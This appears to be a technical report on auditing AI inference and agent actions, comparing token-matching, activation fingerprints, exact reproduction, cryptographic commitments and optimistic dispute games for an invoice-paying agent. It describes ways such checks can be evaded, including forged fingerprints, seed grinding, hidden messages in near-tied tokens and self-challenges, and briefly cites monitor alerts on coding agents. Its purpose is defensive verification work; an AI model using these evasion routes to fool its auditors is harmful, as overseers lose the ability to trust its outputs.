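Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, needs nothing from the operator except the text and the random seed. Most serving software picks tokens by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so an auditor who knows the seed can add the same noise. Suppose the agent is about to write the account number for the 480-euro payment, and the auditor's run gives these totals:

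| Candidate | Model's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 6.7 |

The auditor's run picks 9. If the operator's record also has 9, the gap is zero. If it has 7, the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it has 8, the gap is 5.6, which would be very hard to explain by rounding.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. The operator's and auditor's tokens matched more than 98% of the time. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for runs known to be honest. After 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly distinguished honest replies from those of a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Detecting that only the model's working memory had been rounded to 8 bits typically took 1,000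 to 5,000 tokens.

A day's sample contains enough tokens for the auditor to detect that the operator has been serving a coarser model, but an average is little help in checking one payment. The auditor would also have to look at the largest gaps to catch a single altered account number. Karvonen and colleagues recommend tracking several such measures together, although they didn't test a case like this one.

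They also found that which setups count as "honest" is partly a matter of definition. For one of the models, a correct setup with different serving software deviated about as much as one with 8-bit working memory, so they left the correct setup out of their main comparison. An audit contract should therefore list the GPUs and software that the operator may use. A narrow list also makes the check more sensitive. For the same model, a small change in the randomness setting was hard to detect when the honest runs came from different GPUs, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the operator and auditor used the same setup.

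The operator must not be free to choose the seed, because it could try different seeds until the model picked the account the operator wanted. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring token avoids this problem because it needs no seed.

Without the seed, the auditor can only measure how likely the model is to produce the text, and this measure is easy to manipulate. Karvonen and colleagues served a 4-bit model and adjusted its randomness until its replies were as likely, on average, as the original's. Detectors based on likelihood then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

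### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Comparing tokens can miss a slightly altered model, which still picks the same token most of the time. The model's internal values, called activations, reveal more but take up a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that storing just the last layer's activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 TB for a 70-billion-parameter model.

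TOPLOC stores a fingerprint instead. For every 32 new tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest activations at one position, because rounding affects large values least. The operator then fits a polynomial through all 128 pairs of position and value and keeps only the coefficients, which take 258 bytes. If an action in the example generated 512 tokens, it would need 16 fingerprints plus one for the prompt, or about 4.4 KB. A full day of actions would take 44 MB.

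The auditor runs the model over the text, finds the 128 largest activations and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. Each activation is a floating-point number, with an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents agree. Across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Among three altered prompts, the hardest change to detect was a short instruction to praise tacos, which caused at least 67 of the 128 exponents (52%) to differ.

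Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the limits after looking at the same kind of test data. *TensorCommitments*, which presents a competing method, tested TOPLOC on other attacks, including small changes to prompts, and found that it detected 83% of them. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt changes and light retraining are much harder to detect.

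TOPLOC also has a more basic gap, which is that a matching fingerprint shows that the activations fit the text, but not that the model generated it. A dishonest operator could write "pay 480 euros into account 8" itself, run the real model over that sentence and store a perfect fingerprint. It could also let a small model write every reply and use the large one only for fingerprints, which would still save money because a model reads a text faster than it generates one. Token-DiFR is designed to catch this, because it checks the choice of each token.

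*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on strangers' computers, whose work the project can't simply trust. Its validators combine TOPLOC with other checks, including one on how the tokens were sampled. They can audit a random selection of batches up to 100 times faster than the original computers generated them.

Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, stores a few random combinations of all the activations instead of only the largest activations. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and used 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It has the same gap, so they recommend combining it with Token-DiFR for high-stakes uses.

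### Reproducing a run bit for bit

Any tolerance leaves a dishonest operator some room. It could, for example, hide messages in its choices between nearly tied tokens. In June 2026, Cankaya showed that the auditor often doesn't need a tolerance. Ordinary serving software gave identical results every time, down to the last bit, as long as the conditions stayed the same. To recreate them, an auditor needs to know:

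- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used for serving
- how the operator divided the model among its GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. A server that reads some prompts while generating replies to others also has to record each request's stage and length. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests never affected the result, so the auditor can fill the rest of the batch with any text and doesn't need to see other customers' prompts.

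With these records, the check either passes or fails. The operator can store a single hash of the activations near the end of the computation, and the auditor recomputes it. If the auditor also has the seed and the sampling settings, the check covers the exact tokens and can be conclusive for a single payment. It takes longer than the tolerant methods because the auditor has to repeat the generation step by step, since processing the finished text in one pass rounds differently from generating it.

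The method fails if the software adds up partial results in the order they arrive, because nobody can recreate that order. Cankaya found this only in certain code for models with integer weights, but it may be more common. When Lim and Yong repeated the same GPU run 20 times, four of the repeats produced different tokens, and they haven't identified the code responsible. An operator should therefore test its own setup with repeated runs before promising exact reproduction.

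The auditor doesn't need the same GPU to check a sampled action. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPU types on ordinary processors. For a 4,000-token sequence, it exactly reproduced all 71 million values in one attention block of Qwen3-4B. The program is slow, but the auditor runs it only on a small sample. If Cankaya's estimates of processor speed and a tenfold slowdown are right, one 192-core processor would take about 21 hours to check the 459 sampled actions. Cankaya warns that the slowdown could be larger, and has not yet tested the program on a model with 32 billion parameters.

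### What the auditor must have

To re-run a model, the auditor needs its weights, which are public for an open model, and permission to read the full prompt, including the customer's invoice.

If the weights are secret, the auditor can run the check inside trusted hardware. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the operator records activations at the boundaries between blocks of the computation. A protected program then recomputes selected blocks and checks whether the results match the recorded activations within a tolerance. The auditor learns whether they match without seeing the weights, but has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

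### Opening a random path through the computation

An auditor can also check parts of a run without repeating it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the operator commit to every activation and then reveal a few that the auditor picks at random:

1. Before serving anyone, the operator publishes a commitment to the weights.
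2. For each request, it runs the model, puts all the activations into a Merkle tree and sends the root with the reply. The list of activations is called the trace.
3. The auditor sends a random number.
4. The number selects one value in the last layer, then one of the values that fed into it from the layer before, and so on back to the input.
5. For each value on this path, the operator reveals all the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them, with the hashes that tie them to the two commitments.
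6. The auditor recomputes each value on the path.

Suppose a value on the path has three inputs, 2, 1 and 3, with weights 0.5, −1 and 1. Their weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. If the layer then leaves positive numbers unchanged, the trace must contain 3 at that point, and a value of 4 would fail the check.

The auditor follows a path because isolated checks would often miss the problem. Two versions of a model behave almost identically in their early layers and differ more in later ones, so a random check near the input would usually pass. The path also links the output to the prompt, which the operator can't change.

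On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds. The operator then revealed about 3.4 MB, which took 12 milliseconds to check. On the same computer, a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check, but was only 183 kB. The auditor needs only the commitment to the weights, but each opening reveals some of the weights.

The 5.8 milliseconds are for activation tables with 64 rows, presumably one per token. An action with 4,096 tokens would have 64 times as many rows, so the commitment would take about 0.4 seconds if the time grows in proportion. Storage is a bigger problem for a nightly audit. At two bytes per value, the trace of one such action would be about 6.4 GB, or 64 TB for the whole day. To avoid storing that much, the operator would have to recreate the selected traces after the draw, which requires the bit-for-bit reproduction described above.

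### The assumption behind the path check

A full proof will almost certainly fail verification if any step is false. The path check relies instead on a statistical assumption that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation. Under this assumption, if two models give substantially different outputs, their activations also differ in many places. They prove that the check catches a substituted model if trace separation holds and random paths find the differences, but they can support both conditions only with experiments.

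One experiment compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5%, using only 25 short texts. The activations differed in every block, by 0.013 on average in the first and 0.267 in the last. Another test tried to forge a trace by adjusting the activations step by step until they fitted the real weights. In 3.5 million path checks, the smallest average error was 0.373, whereas a successful forgery would need an error close to zero.

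To change one payment, an operator can run the real model, keep the real activations and raise a single value in the last layer, the score for "8". Only a path that starts at that value would reveal the change. Anchuri and colleagues show that one random path can't guarantee a better chance of detection than one in N, where N is the number of values in the widest layer. With 4,096 values, the auditor would need almost 19,000 paths for a 99% chance. The method is therefore suited to checking whether the operator is serving a cheaper model, but not whether somebody has tampered with a particular payment.

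### Choosing which layers to check

*TensorCommitments* also commits to activations and checks a sample of them, but concentrates on the layers that matter most. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the commitments and openings added 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97%, to a run of about ten seconds. Checking them took 12 milliseconds without a GPU, although the auditor needs the weights to recompute the selected values. The scheme also depends on a one-time setup that creates secret numbers, which must then be destroyed. In the paper's own tests, it detected 96% of attacks.

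To choose the layers, the method measures how unevenly each layer's weights amplify different inputs. Layers that amplify a few directions far more than the rest tend to have the greatest effect on the output. A statistic called α is low for such layers, and each layer gets the score

score = (highest α − its α) / (highest α − lowest α) × its share of the parameters.

The auditor then picks the run of neighbouring layers with the highest total score that the budget allows. Suppose a model has three layers of equal size, A, B and C, with α values of 2, 3 and 4. Their scores are 1/3, 1/6 and 0. If the budget covers two layers, the auditor picks A and B.

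The paper recommends choosing layers at random in some audits, after the operator has committed, so that cheating in layer C still carries a risk of being caught. If the auditor follows the scores in 80% of audits, and the random choice includes C half the time, then C has a 10% chance of being checked. An operator is still less likely to be caught cheating in C than in A. The paper's tests of the scoring rule used attacks that altered random layers, so they don't show how well the rule works against someone who knows the scores.

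These checks can also use cryptographic proofs for the selected parts, so the auditor doesn't need the weights. In Lim and Yong's test with a 70-billion-parameter model, committing to 163 parts and proving five of them took 21 minutes. The proof was 4.34 MiB, and checking it took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. However, the prototype first needed 13.5 hours to run the integer version of the model, so it is still far from practical for a daily audit.

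The main options compare as follows:

| Method | Cost when serving | Cost per audited action | What the auditor must have | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | almost none | one pass through the model | weights, prompt, seed | over many tokens, the replies fit the agreed model and settings |
| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues) | 258 bytes per 32 new tokens | one pass through the model | weights, prompt, fingerprints | the activations fit the text, whoever wrote it |
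| Exact reproduction (Cankaya) | a record of the setup and batch sizes, and one hash | a repeat of the generation, step by step | weights, prompt, seed, records | the model produced exactly these values |
| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | 5.8 ms for a short text | 3.4 MB to transfer and 12 ms to check | commitment to the weights, prompt | a substantially different model is unlikely |
| Selected layers (*TensorCommitments*) | up to 0.97% more time, including the openings | 12 ms, without a GPU | weights, prompt | the sampled values are correct within a tolerance |

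## Proving only when someone disputes a result

Suppose an agent makes a payment into account 8, but when an auditor reruns the model, it outputs account 9. The operator can reply that the auditor made the mistake. A referee could run the model a third time, but if everyone trusted the referee and it had the hardware and time to do this, it could have run the agent in the first place.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how a client with little computing power can settle disagreements between servers about a result. In this arrangement, called refereed delegation, the client gives the same job to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest, whereas a majority vote would need more than half to be honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype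 for Windows programs and reports tests of it on live cloud servers.

Many later systems use only one server and rely on outsiders to check it. The operator publishes a result without a proof, and the result becomes final unless somebody disputes it within the challenge window. People call these systems optimistic because they treat results as correct by default. The example service would save the $640 a day it would otherwise spend on proofs, provided that somebody else checks its results.

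### Ten rounds to find one step

A program changes the contents of the computer's memory, called its state, one step at a time. If two parties start with the same state and end with different ones, there must be a first step after which their states differ. They can find it by repeatedly halving the range of steps, and the referee then runs only that step.

Suppose the model's choice of an account takes 1,024 steps. Both sides agree on state 0, which contains the committed weights and prompt. The operator has committed to a final state in which the agent pays account 8. The challenger has run the same program and commits to a final state in which the agent pays account 9. They exchange only hashes of states, and each hash is a Merkle root over the whole memory.

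Under the rules that Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, use, the challenger commits in each round to the state halfway through the disputed range, and the operator agrees or disagrees. If the operator agrees, the dispute moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. If the operator falsified step 700, the rounds could go like this:

| Round | Last agreed state | First disputed state | Halfway state | Operator's answer |
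|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 512 | agrees |
| 2 | 512 | 1,024 | 768 | disagrees |
| 3 | 512 | 768 | 640 | agrees |
| 4 | 640 | 768 | 704 | disagrees |
| 5 | 640 | 704 | 672 | agrees |
| 6 | 672 | 704 | 688 | agrees |
| 7 | 688 | 704 | 696 | agrees |
| 8 | 696 | 704 | 700 | disagrees |
| 9 | 696 | 700 | 698 | agrees |
| 10 | 698 | 700 | 699 | agrees |

Both sides now agree on state 699 and disagree about state 700. They give the referee the few values that step 700 reads, each with a path of hashes up to the agreed root of state 699. The referee runs the step and compares the result with the two claims.

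An honest challenger wins no matter how the operator answers. All of the challenger's states are correct, so every state that the operator agrees to is correct too. The operator could reject the correct state 512 in the first round, but it would then have to defend a false state 512 as the result of a correct state 0. Each half that the dispute moves to, down to the final single step, begins with a correct state and ends with a false claim by the operator. Staying silent doesn't help the operator, because a party that misses a deadline loses. An honest operator defeats a false challenge for the same reasons. If both sides lie, the referee catches one of them but may accept the other's wrong result.

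Doubling the number of steps adds only one round. If each of the 130 trillion multiplications behind the real payment counted as a step, 47 rounds would be enough. Conway and colleagues also suggest two ways to reduce the number of rounds. If each round uses 31 intermediate states instead of one, 1,024 steps take two rounds. Alternatively, the search could stop after five rounds, with 32 steps left, and a cryptographic proof could cover those.

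### A referee with four gigabytes of memory

In opML, the referee is a blockchain program that can run one instruction of a virtual machine, a simple simulated computer with at most 4 GB of memory. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model that Conway and colleagues use takes up about 26 GB. The virtual machine also can't use a GPU, so the two sides would need a very long time to compute all the disputed states.

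Conway and colleagues therefore split the dispute into two phases. In the first, the two sides treat the model as a sequence of large operations, such as matrix multiplications. They run these at normal speed on their own GPUs and search for the first one with a disputed result. In the second phase, they run only that operation in the virtual machine and search for a single disputed instruction. The virtual machine loads each piece of data when it needs it, using a hash as the key.

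Splitting the search into two phases reduces the number of states each side has to commit to, but not the number of rounds. If a model has 1,000 operations of a million instructions each, a single search takes 30 rounds and each side commits to about a billion states. The two phases take 10 and 20 rounds, and each side commits to only about a million states. Conway and colleagues expect this to speed up disputes by the same factor that a GPU is faster than the virtual machine, often tens or hundreds of times. They base that estimate on a formula, not on timed disputes.

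The GPU and the virtual machine must give identical results, so opML uses fixed-point numbers and software that performs floating-point arithmetic the same way on every machine. Using fixed-point numbers may slightly reduce accuracy.

### Making GPUs agree

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) ends the search at a whole operation, which the referee runs itself, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed for the full model. Each side describes every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and sends the referee a hash of each description. These hashes total 160 kB per side for a model with 5,000 operations, so the referee can find the first difference in one round.

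The referee often doesn't need to compute anything. If the two sides name different operations, it looks up the right one in the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, it checks which version matches the starting commitment or the earlier operation that produced the input. It runs the operation only if they agree on the inputs but claim different outputs.

All this assumes that honest parties get identical results on different GPUs, which ordinary software doesn't guarantee. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of additions. It still computes many entries of a matrix product at once, but adds the terms of each entry one after another. On A100 GPUs, a Llama model with one billion parameters took 58% longer with RepOps, and one with eight billion took 98% longer. On the older T4, the smaller model took 218% longer.

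RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per machine. The example model's weights would take up 128 GB in that format, more than any GPU in the tests could hold. Cankaya's method is an alternative that reproduces results exactly with ordinary software, but challengers would then need the same type of GPU or the much slower program that imitates it.

Verde is designed mainly for training, where a dispute can cover weeks of work. Both sides save checkpoints, and in a dispute they rerun only the stretch between two of them, saving more closely spaced checkpoints as they go. With 20 checkpoints at each level, Arun and colleagues calculate that each side repeats less than 6% of the training run. An agent's action is short enough for both sides to rerun in full.

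Verde needs less computing than a cryptographic proof. It uses two servers that each take about twice as long as normal, so the total is about four times the normal computing, compared with about 50 times for Sable.

### Allowing for rounding

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets everyone use ordinary GPU software and tolerates small differences in the results. The researchers ran each model on four types of GPU with 50 inputs and measured how much the results of every operation differed. They set the limits for each operation at three times the largest differences they saw.

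In a dispute, the operator divides the model's operations into consecutive groups, and the challenger picks the first group whose results exceed the limits. They repeat this within the chosen group until a single operation is left, which the challenger can test in two ways.

The first test uses a mathematical bound on rounding errors. When a computer adds n numbers one after another in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 5,120 numbers, this is 0.03% of that sum. Rounding errors partly cancel, so TAO normally uses a tighter bound of about 4 × √n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum, or 0.0017% in this example. This bound holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if the errors are independent. The operator has to prove that its result is within the bound, but only for one operation.

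In language models, real differences between GPUs are still 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds, which leaves some room for cheating. The challenger can therefore ask a small committee to rerun the operation and vote on whether the result is within the measured limits. This weakens the original guarantee, because most of the committee must be honest.

Yao and colleagues tested both methods against an attacker who makes small changes throughout the computation to alter the model's next token. Such an attack could change "account 9" to "account 8". With only the tighter mathematical bounds, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. With the measured limits, none of 1,000 honest runs led to a dispute and the attack never succeeded, though a cleverer attack might do better.

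In normal operation, TAO's settings made Qwen3-8B only 0.3% slower than it was in 32-bit arithmetic without them. Most operators serve models in 8 or 16 bits, so they would have to switch to 32-bit, which is slower, or measure new limits for their own format.

A dispute about Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds and required the challenger to do 0.46 to 1.00 times the computation of a normal run, in addition to the run that revealed the problem. Splitting the computation into about 12 groups per round instead of two reduced a dispute over a smaller model from 11 rounds to about three. For a reply with many tokens, the two sides would first search for the disputed token, which adds nine rounds if the reply has 512 tokens. Two candidate tokens can also score so closely that differences within the allowed tolerance determine which one is chosen, so Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance.

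| System | Overhead in normal running | Work in a dispute | How the last step is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| opML | depends on fixed-point or software arithmetic | estimated to be tens to hundreds of times faster than with one phase | a blockchain program runs one instruction |
| Verde | 58% to 98% on A100 GPUs | less than 6% of a training run, by calculation | the referee runs one operation |
| TAO | 0.3% over 32-bit arithmetic | 0.39 to 1.24 times a normal run | a rounding bound or a committee vote |

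### Who is able to challenge

Conway and colleagues compare systems that need one honest checker with systems that need an honest majority. If each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. This assumes that the checkers are independent, but Arun and colleagues warn that they may collude or suffer the same fault, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre. At least one honest checker must also be watching.

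Rerunning the computation behind one suspicious payment costs less than a tenth of a cent, excluding the time to load the model, so computing cost is hardly an obstacle. Getting access to the model and prompt is much harder. A challenger needs all the weights and the whole prompt, as does an auditor who reruns a sampled action, although the referee needs only the inputs of the last step. Yao and colleagues therefore intend TAO for open models, or for settings where authorised parties can rerun the computation.

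Anyone can download the weights of the example's open model, but the prompts aren't public. If the operator shows the prompts only to an appointed auditor, that auditor may be the only one who can challenge a result. In that case, the whole system fails if the auditor is lazy or bribed. A customer who gets the prompt for their own payment can check only that payment. If the weights are secret too, even the customer can't check it without the operator's permission.

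A challenge also can't undo a payment that a forged invoice tricked the model into requesting, because the operator ran the model correctly.

### The verifier's dilemma

A challenger who reruns all 10,000 daily actions spends about $7.40 a day on GPU time. If a successful challenge pays $5,000, the challenger breaks even when the operator cheats about once every 22 months, or once in 6.8 million actions. If the operator never cheats, challengers lose money and eventually stop checking, and the operator can then cheat without being caught.

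Conway and colleagues describe this verifier's dilemma as a game. Let C be the cost of checking a result, R the reward for catching a false one, and L the challenger's own loss if a false result gets through. In equilibrium, the operator cheats with probability

p = C / (R + L).

In the example, C is about 0.07 cents and L is zero for a stranger, which gives the figure of one in 6.8 million. A customer who stands to lose 480 euros has a slightly stronger reason to check. If ten strangers compete for the same reward, each can expect only a tenth of it, so cheating must be ten times as common before checking is worth the money.

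The equilibrium rate is low because rerunning a model costs little compared with the reward. Losing one payment in several million may be acceptable if no payment exceeds a few hundred euros, but much less so if a single payment could exceed the operator's deposit.

To make checking pay even when nobody cheats, Conway and colleagues add an attention challenge:

1. The operator publishes a hash of its own address and the result, but keeps the result secret for now.
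2. Each challenger computes the result and hashes it with its own address. If the hash is below a certain threshold, the challenger must respond.
3. The operator reveals the result. If the result stands, any challenger who should have responded but didn't, or who responded wrongly, pays a penalty.

Challengers who skip the computation don't know whether they have to respond. If the chance of being selected times the penalty exceeds the cost of checking, checking always costs less than skipping it. With a penalty of $100, the example service would need to select each challenger only about once in 136,000 actions, or once every two weeks. In Conway and colleagues' own example, the mechanism adds 0.2 cents to a request that costs 0.1 cents to compute.

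The test works only if the result is hard to guess. If the result were just "pay 480 euros into account 9", a challenger who hadn't run the model could try likely accounts and amounts until one matched the operator's hash. The hashed result should therefore include something that is hard to guess without running the model, such as its final activations. A challenger could still pass by buying the result from another challenger who had computed it.

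TAO combines voluntary challenges with random audits funded by users' fees, so some checking continues even if all the volunteers lose interest. However, Yao and colleagues calculate the incentives by assuming that an operator who tampers with a result gains only the fee for the task. An operator who redirects a payment could gain the payment as well.

### Winning a dispute and earning almost nothing

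A challenger who catches a false result may still not get the promised reward. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) examines this problem in optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside a blockchain and post the results there. Whoever posts a result must leave a deposit, and a successful challenger is supposed to receive some or all of it.

A cheating operator can register its own challenger account. When an honest challenger objects, the operator challenges itself from that account and finishes that dispute first. The system rejects the false result, but the reward goes back to the operator. If D is the deposit and α is the share that goes to the winner, the operator loses only (1 − α) × D. Lee finds that α is close to 1 in most rollups, so the loss is close to zero.

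An operator without such an account can auction off the first place. Several challengers have a valid case, but only the first to finish gets paid, so they bid for a guarantee of finishing first. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If n bidders value the reward at amounts spread evenly over a range of width μ, the operator's expected loss is

(1 − α) × D + 2μ / (n + 1).

With a deposit of 100,000 euros, α = 1, nine bidders and a range of 1,000 euros, the operator loses 200 euros. The winner gains 100 euros on average, minus the cost of taking part. More bidders or a larger α would reduce the operator's loss further.

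Lee may overstate how many challengers would join. The condition for joining compares the winner's gain with the cost of taking part, but bidders don't know in advance who will win. Each of the nine has a one in nine chance of gaining 100 euros, an expected gain of about 11 euros. If taking part costs more than that, some will stay away. The trick with the operator's own account doesn't depend on any bidders.

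Lee proposes two remedies. The system could hold the reward in escrow until all challenges to a result have ended, then divide it by a fixed rule that favours whoever objected first. But people who watch the blockchain's pending transactions could copy a challenge and try to get their copy processed first. Alternatively, challengers could first submit a hash of their decision and reveal the decision later, so that nobody can copy it. This requires extra transactions, and submitting a hash may itself reveal that a challenge is coming.

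A simpler protection, also based on the formula, is to pay the challenger only part of the deposit. If half of it went to the affected customer or to a common fund, an operator that challenged itself would still lose 50,000 euros. But honest challengers would also earn half as much, which would worsen the verifier's dilemma.

### Waiting for the window to close

According to Nodehi and colleagues, challenge windows on blockchains often last several days, because congestion or deliberate blocking can delay an honest challenger's messages. Until the window closes, nobody knows for certain whether a result will stand. If the bank waits to pay the supplier, holding back 480 euros for a week at 4% annual interest costs about 37 cents, several times as much as Sable's proof of the same action. If the bank pays immediately, a successful challenge can lead only to a refund or a penalty.

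Conway and colleagues argued in 2024 that an optimistic result can become final before a proof is ready, because proofs for large models took so long. For a model the size of the one in the example, Sable's proof is now ready and checked within about two minutes, so this can happen only if the dispute window is shorter than that.

A contract between an operator and one auditor could set a much shorter window, because the auditor can rerun an action in about a second. But the window must also outlast the auditor's outages. If the window is ten minutes and the auditor's server is down for an hour, every action from the first 50 minutes of the outage becomes final without a check.

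False challenges can prolong the wait. Conway and colleagues calculate that if all but one of m checkers are malicious and start disputes one after another, they can delay a correct result by up to m − 1 times the length of a dispute. With ten checkers and one-day disputes, the delay could reach nine days. A checker loses a deposit with each false challenge, so only someone who gains from the delay would try it.

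The operator's deposit must stay locked while results are open to challenge. With a one-week window, the example service always has about 70,000 actions open to challenge. If each lost dispute costs 10,000 euros, a deposit of 100,000 euros covers only ten lost disputes.

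## When a delayed check is good enough

Making the bank wait for a proof is worthwhile if the proof is likely enough to prevent a loss that nobody could repair afterwards. For a single action, let

- c be the cost of proving it before it takes effect,
- d the cost of the delay,
- a the cost of the later check that the early proof replaces,
- v the probability of a violation that the proof would catch,
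- H the harm from such a violation, and
- u the share of that harm that later correction can't undo.

An operator who checks first pays c + d. An operator who checks later pays a, and also loses v·u·H on average, because the later check finds the violation but recovers only part of the harm. Checking first therefore pays when

v·u·H > c + d − a.

This rule and the examples below are illustrative arithmetic, not findings from a published study. Suppose c is 6.4 cents (the price of one Sable proof), v is 1 in 10,000, u is 1, and d and a are zero. Checking first is worth the price if a violation costs $1,000, because the expected loss is 10 cents, but not if it costs $10, because the expected loss is only 0.1 cents. The break-even point is a violation costing $640, which is more than the 480-euro payment is worth unless a euro is worth over $1.33.

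The break-even point depends on the two costs assumed to be zero, those of the later proof and the delay. An operator who would otherwise prove every action in batches of four pays 4.4 cents for the later proof, so proving first costs only 2 cents more and the break-even point falls to $200. Counting the cost of delay raises the break-even point. Holding 480 euros for two minutes costs almost nothing in interest, but a person may be waiting. If that person's time is worth $30 an hour, the 111.5 seconds that Sable needs to make and check a proof cost 93 cents, and the break-even point rises to about $9,900 if the later proof is again assumed to cost nothing. The same payment could therefore be worth proving first at night, when nobody is waiting, but not during the day.

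### How often a proof would catch something

The least certain number is v, and the break-even point is proportional to it. The table shows the smallest irreversible loss that justifies checking first, again with d and a at zero. Its cost for the spending-limit proof is an overestimate because it assumes the 14 milliseconds of computation run on a rented GPU.

| Chance of a violation the proof would catch | Proof of the model's computation | Proof of a spending limit |
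|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $6.40 | 0.1 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | $640 | 10 cents |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $64,000 | $10 |

A spending-limit proof is worth its cost for almost any payment, so the choice between an immediate and a delayed check mostly matters for proofs of the model's computation.

Published figures give only a rough idea of v. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is one alert per 20,000 to 80,000 sessions, if there were 20 to 80 million sessions. The rate per action should be lower, because many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents and each session contains many actions, but violations that the monitor missed would raise it.

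These alerts also concern how models behave, while a proof of inference catches a swapped model or an altered output. The same action can have a v of one in a thousand for one check and zero for another. A rate from coding also doesn't carry over to other work, since agents' uses range from sorting email to cyber espionage, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

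An operator also can't estimate v from a period when the check was already running, because v should be the rate of cheating without the check. If people stop cheating because they expect to be caught, the check finds nothing and looks like a waste of money.

### What later correction can undo

Correction requires that somebody finds the violation. If later checks find only a share q of violations, the share of harm that remains is

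1 − q(1 − u).

Suppose the agent overwrites a customer's address, and restoring the old one repairs 99% of the harm. If the operator checks every edit overnight, 1% of the harm remains. If the operator audits only 2% of edits and nobody else notices the mistake, about 98% of the harm remains on average, even though the edit was easy to reverse.

A full nightly check is usually enough for a **database edit**. At H = $1,000, u = 1% and v = 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.1 cents per edit, far below the price of a proof. But u rises the longer an error goes uncorrected. If a wrong address is corrected at midnight, the customer loses nothing if the goods ship the next morning, but may lose the whole parcel if they already shipped at noon. The operator also needs a copy of the old record that the agent can't change.

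A payment to a stranger's account is nearly irreversible once the recipient has moved the money on. The operator can promise to compensate the customer, which brings u near zero for the customer but shifts the loss to the operator. Whoever bears the loss has the stronger reason to pay for an early check. For the invoice service, that check should start with the amount and the account, because a proof of inference will pass even if the invoice is forged, as long as the model read it correctly.

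Deleting a **published message** doesn't delete the copies that readers have made, so u is again close to 1, and H can be large if the message contains a customer's medical records. But the rule doesn't support using a proof of inference here either, because such a proof doesn't show whether the text should have been sent. A rule about recipients or attachments can stop some bad messages. For the rest, having a person approve the message or holding it briefly in the outbox is more useful than cryptography.

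**Silent substitution of a cheaper model** is the clearest case for a delayed check. The operator saves at most about 0.13 cents of computing per action, a refund can return the overcharge, and random audits are best at detecting large-scale substitution. The exception is when the cheaper model makes more mistakes with payments or messages, because refunding the computing cost won't recover money sent to the wrong account.

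### How much harm gets through first

With an audit rate of q, an average of (1 − q)/q violations go undetected before one is sampled. At 2%, that is 0.98/0.02 = 49. The number varies widely, with no more than 34 going undetected in half of all cases, but 148 or more in one case out of 20. If each violation is a 480-euro payment to the wrong account, the undetected payments total 23,520 euros on average, and the payment that the auditor catches has also gone out.

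Violations continue while an audit is pending. If the agent makes one bad payment a day and the audit takes a day, the delay adds only one bad payment. The delay matters more when bad payments are more frequent. Suppose 100 of the agent's 10,000 daily payments are bad, and the auditor samples 2% of the day's payments each midnight and checks them at once. The first night's sample has an 87% chance of containing a bad payment, but all 100 have gone out by then. On average, about 115 bad payments go out before the operator knows. If each audit takes another day, the average rises to about 215.

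Auditing every action would remove the first 49 but not the wait for results. An operator worried about rare, isolated violations should therefore raise the audit rate, while one worried about a sudden burst gains more from faster results.

### The cases for gating and for asynchronous proofs

Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026) use a gate, which blocks an action until a check has passed, in *ERC-8354*, the draft Ethereum standard for secret policies described earlier. They accept that records made after an agent has acted help others decide whom to deal with, but call them "useless for interdiction". Their argument is strong for blockchain transfers, where u is close to 1 because no bank can recall the payment.

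The draft also distinguishes three kinds of refusal: a rule forbade the action, no rule allowed it, or the policy engine couldn't evaluate it. Someone who gates irreversible actions needs to know which one occurred, because a forbidden payment should be investigated, while a failed evaluation may only need to be retried.

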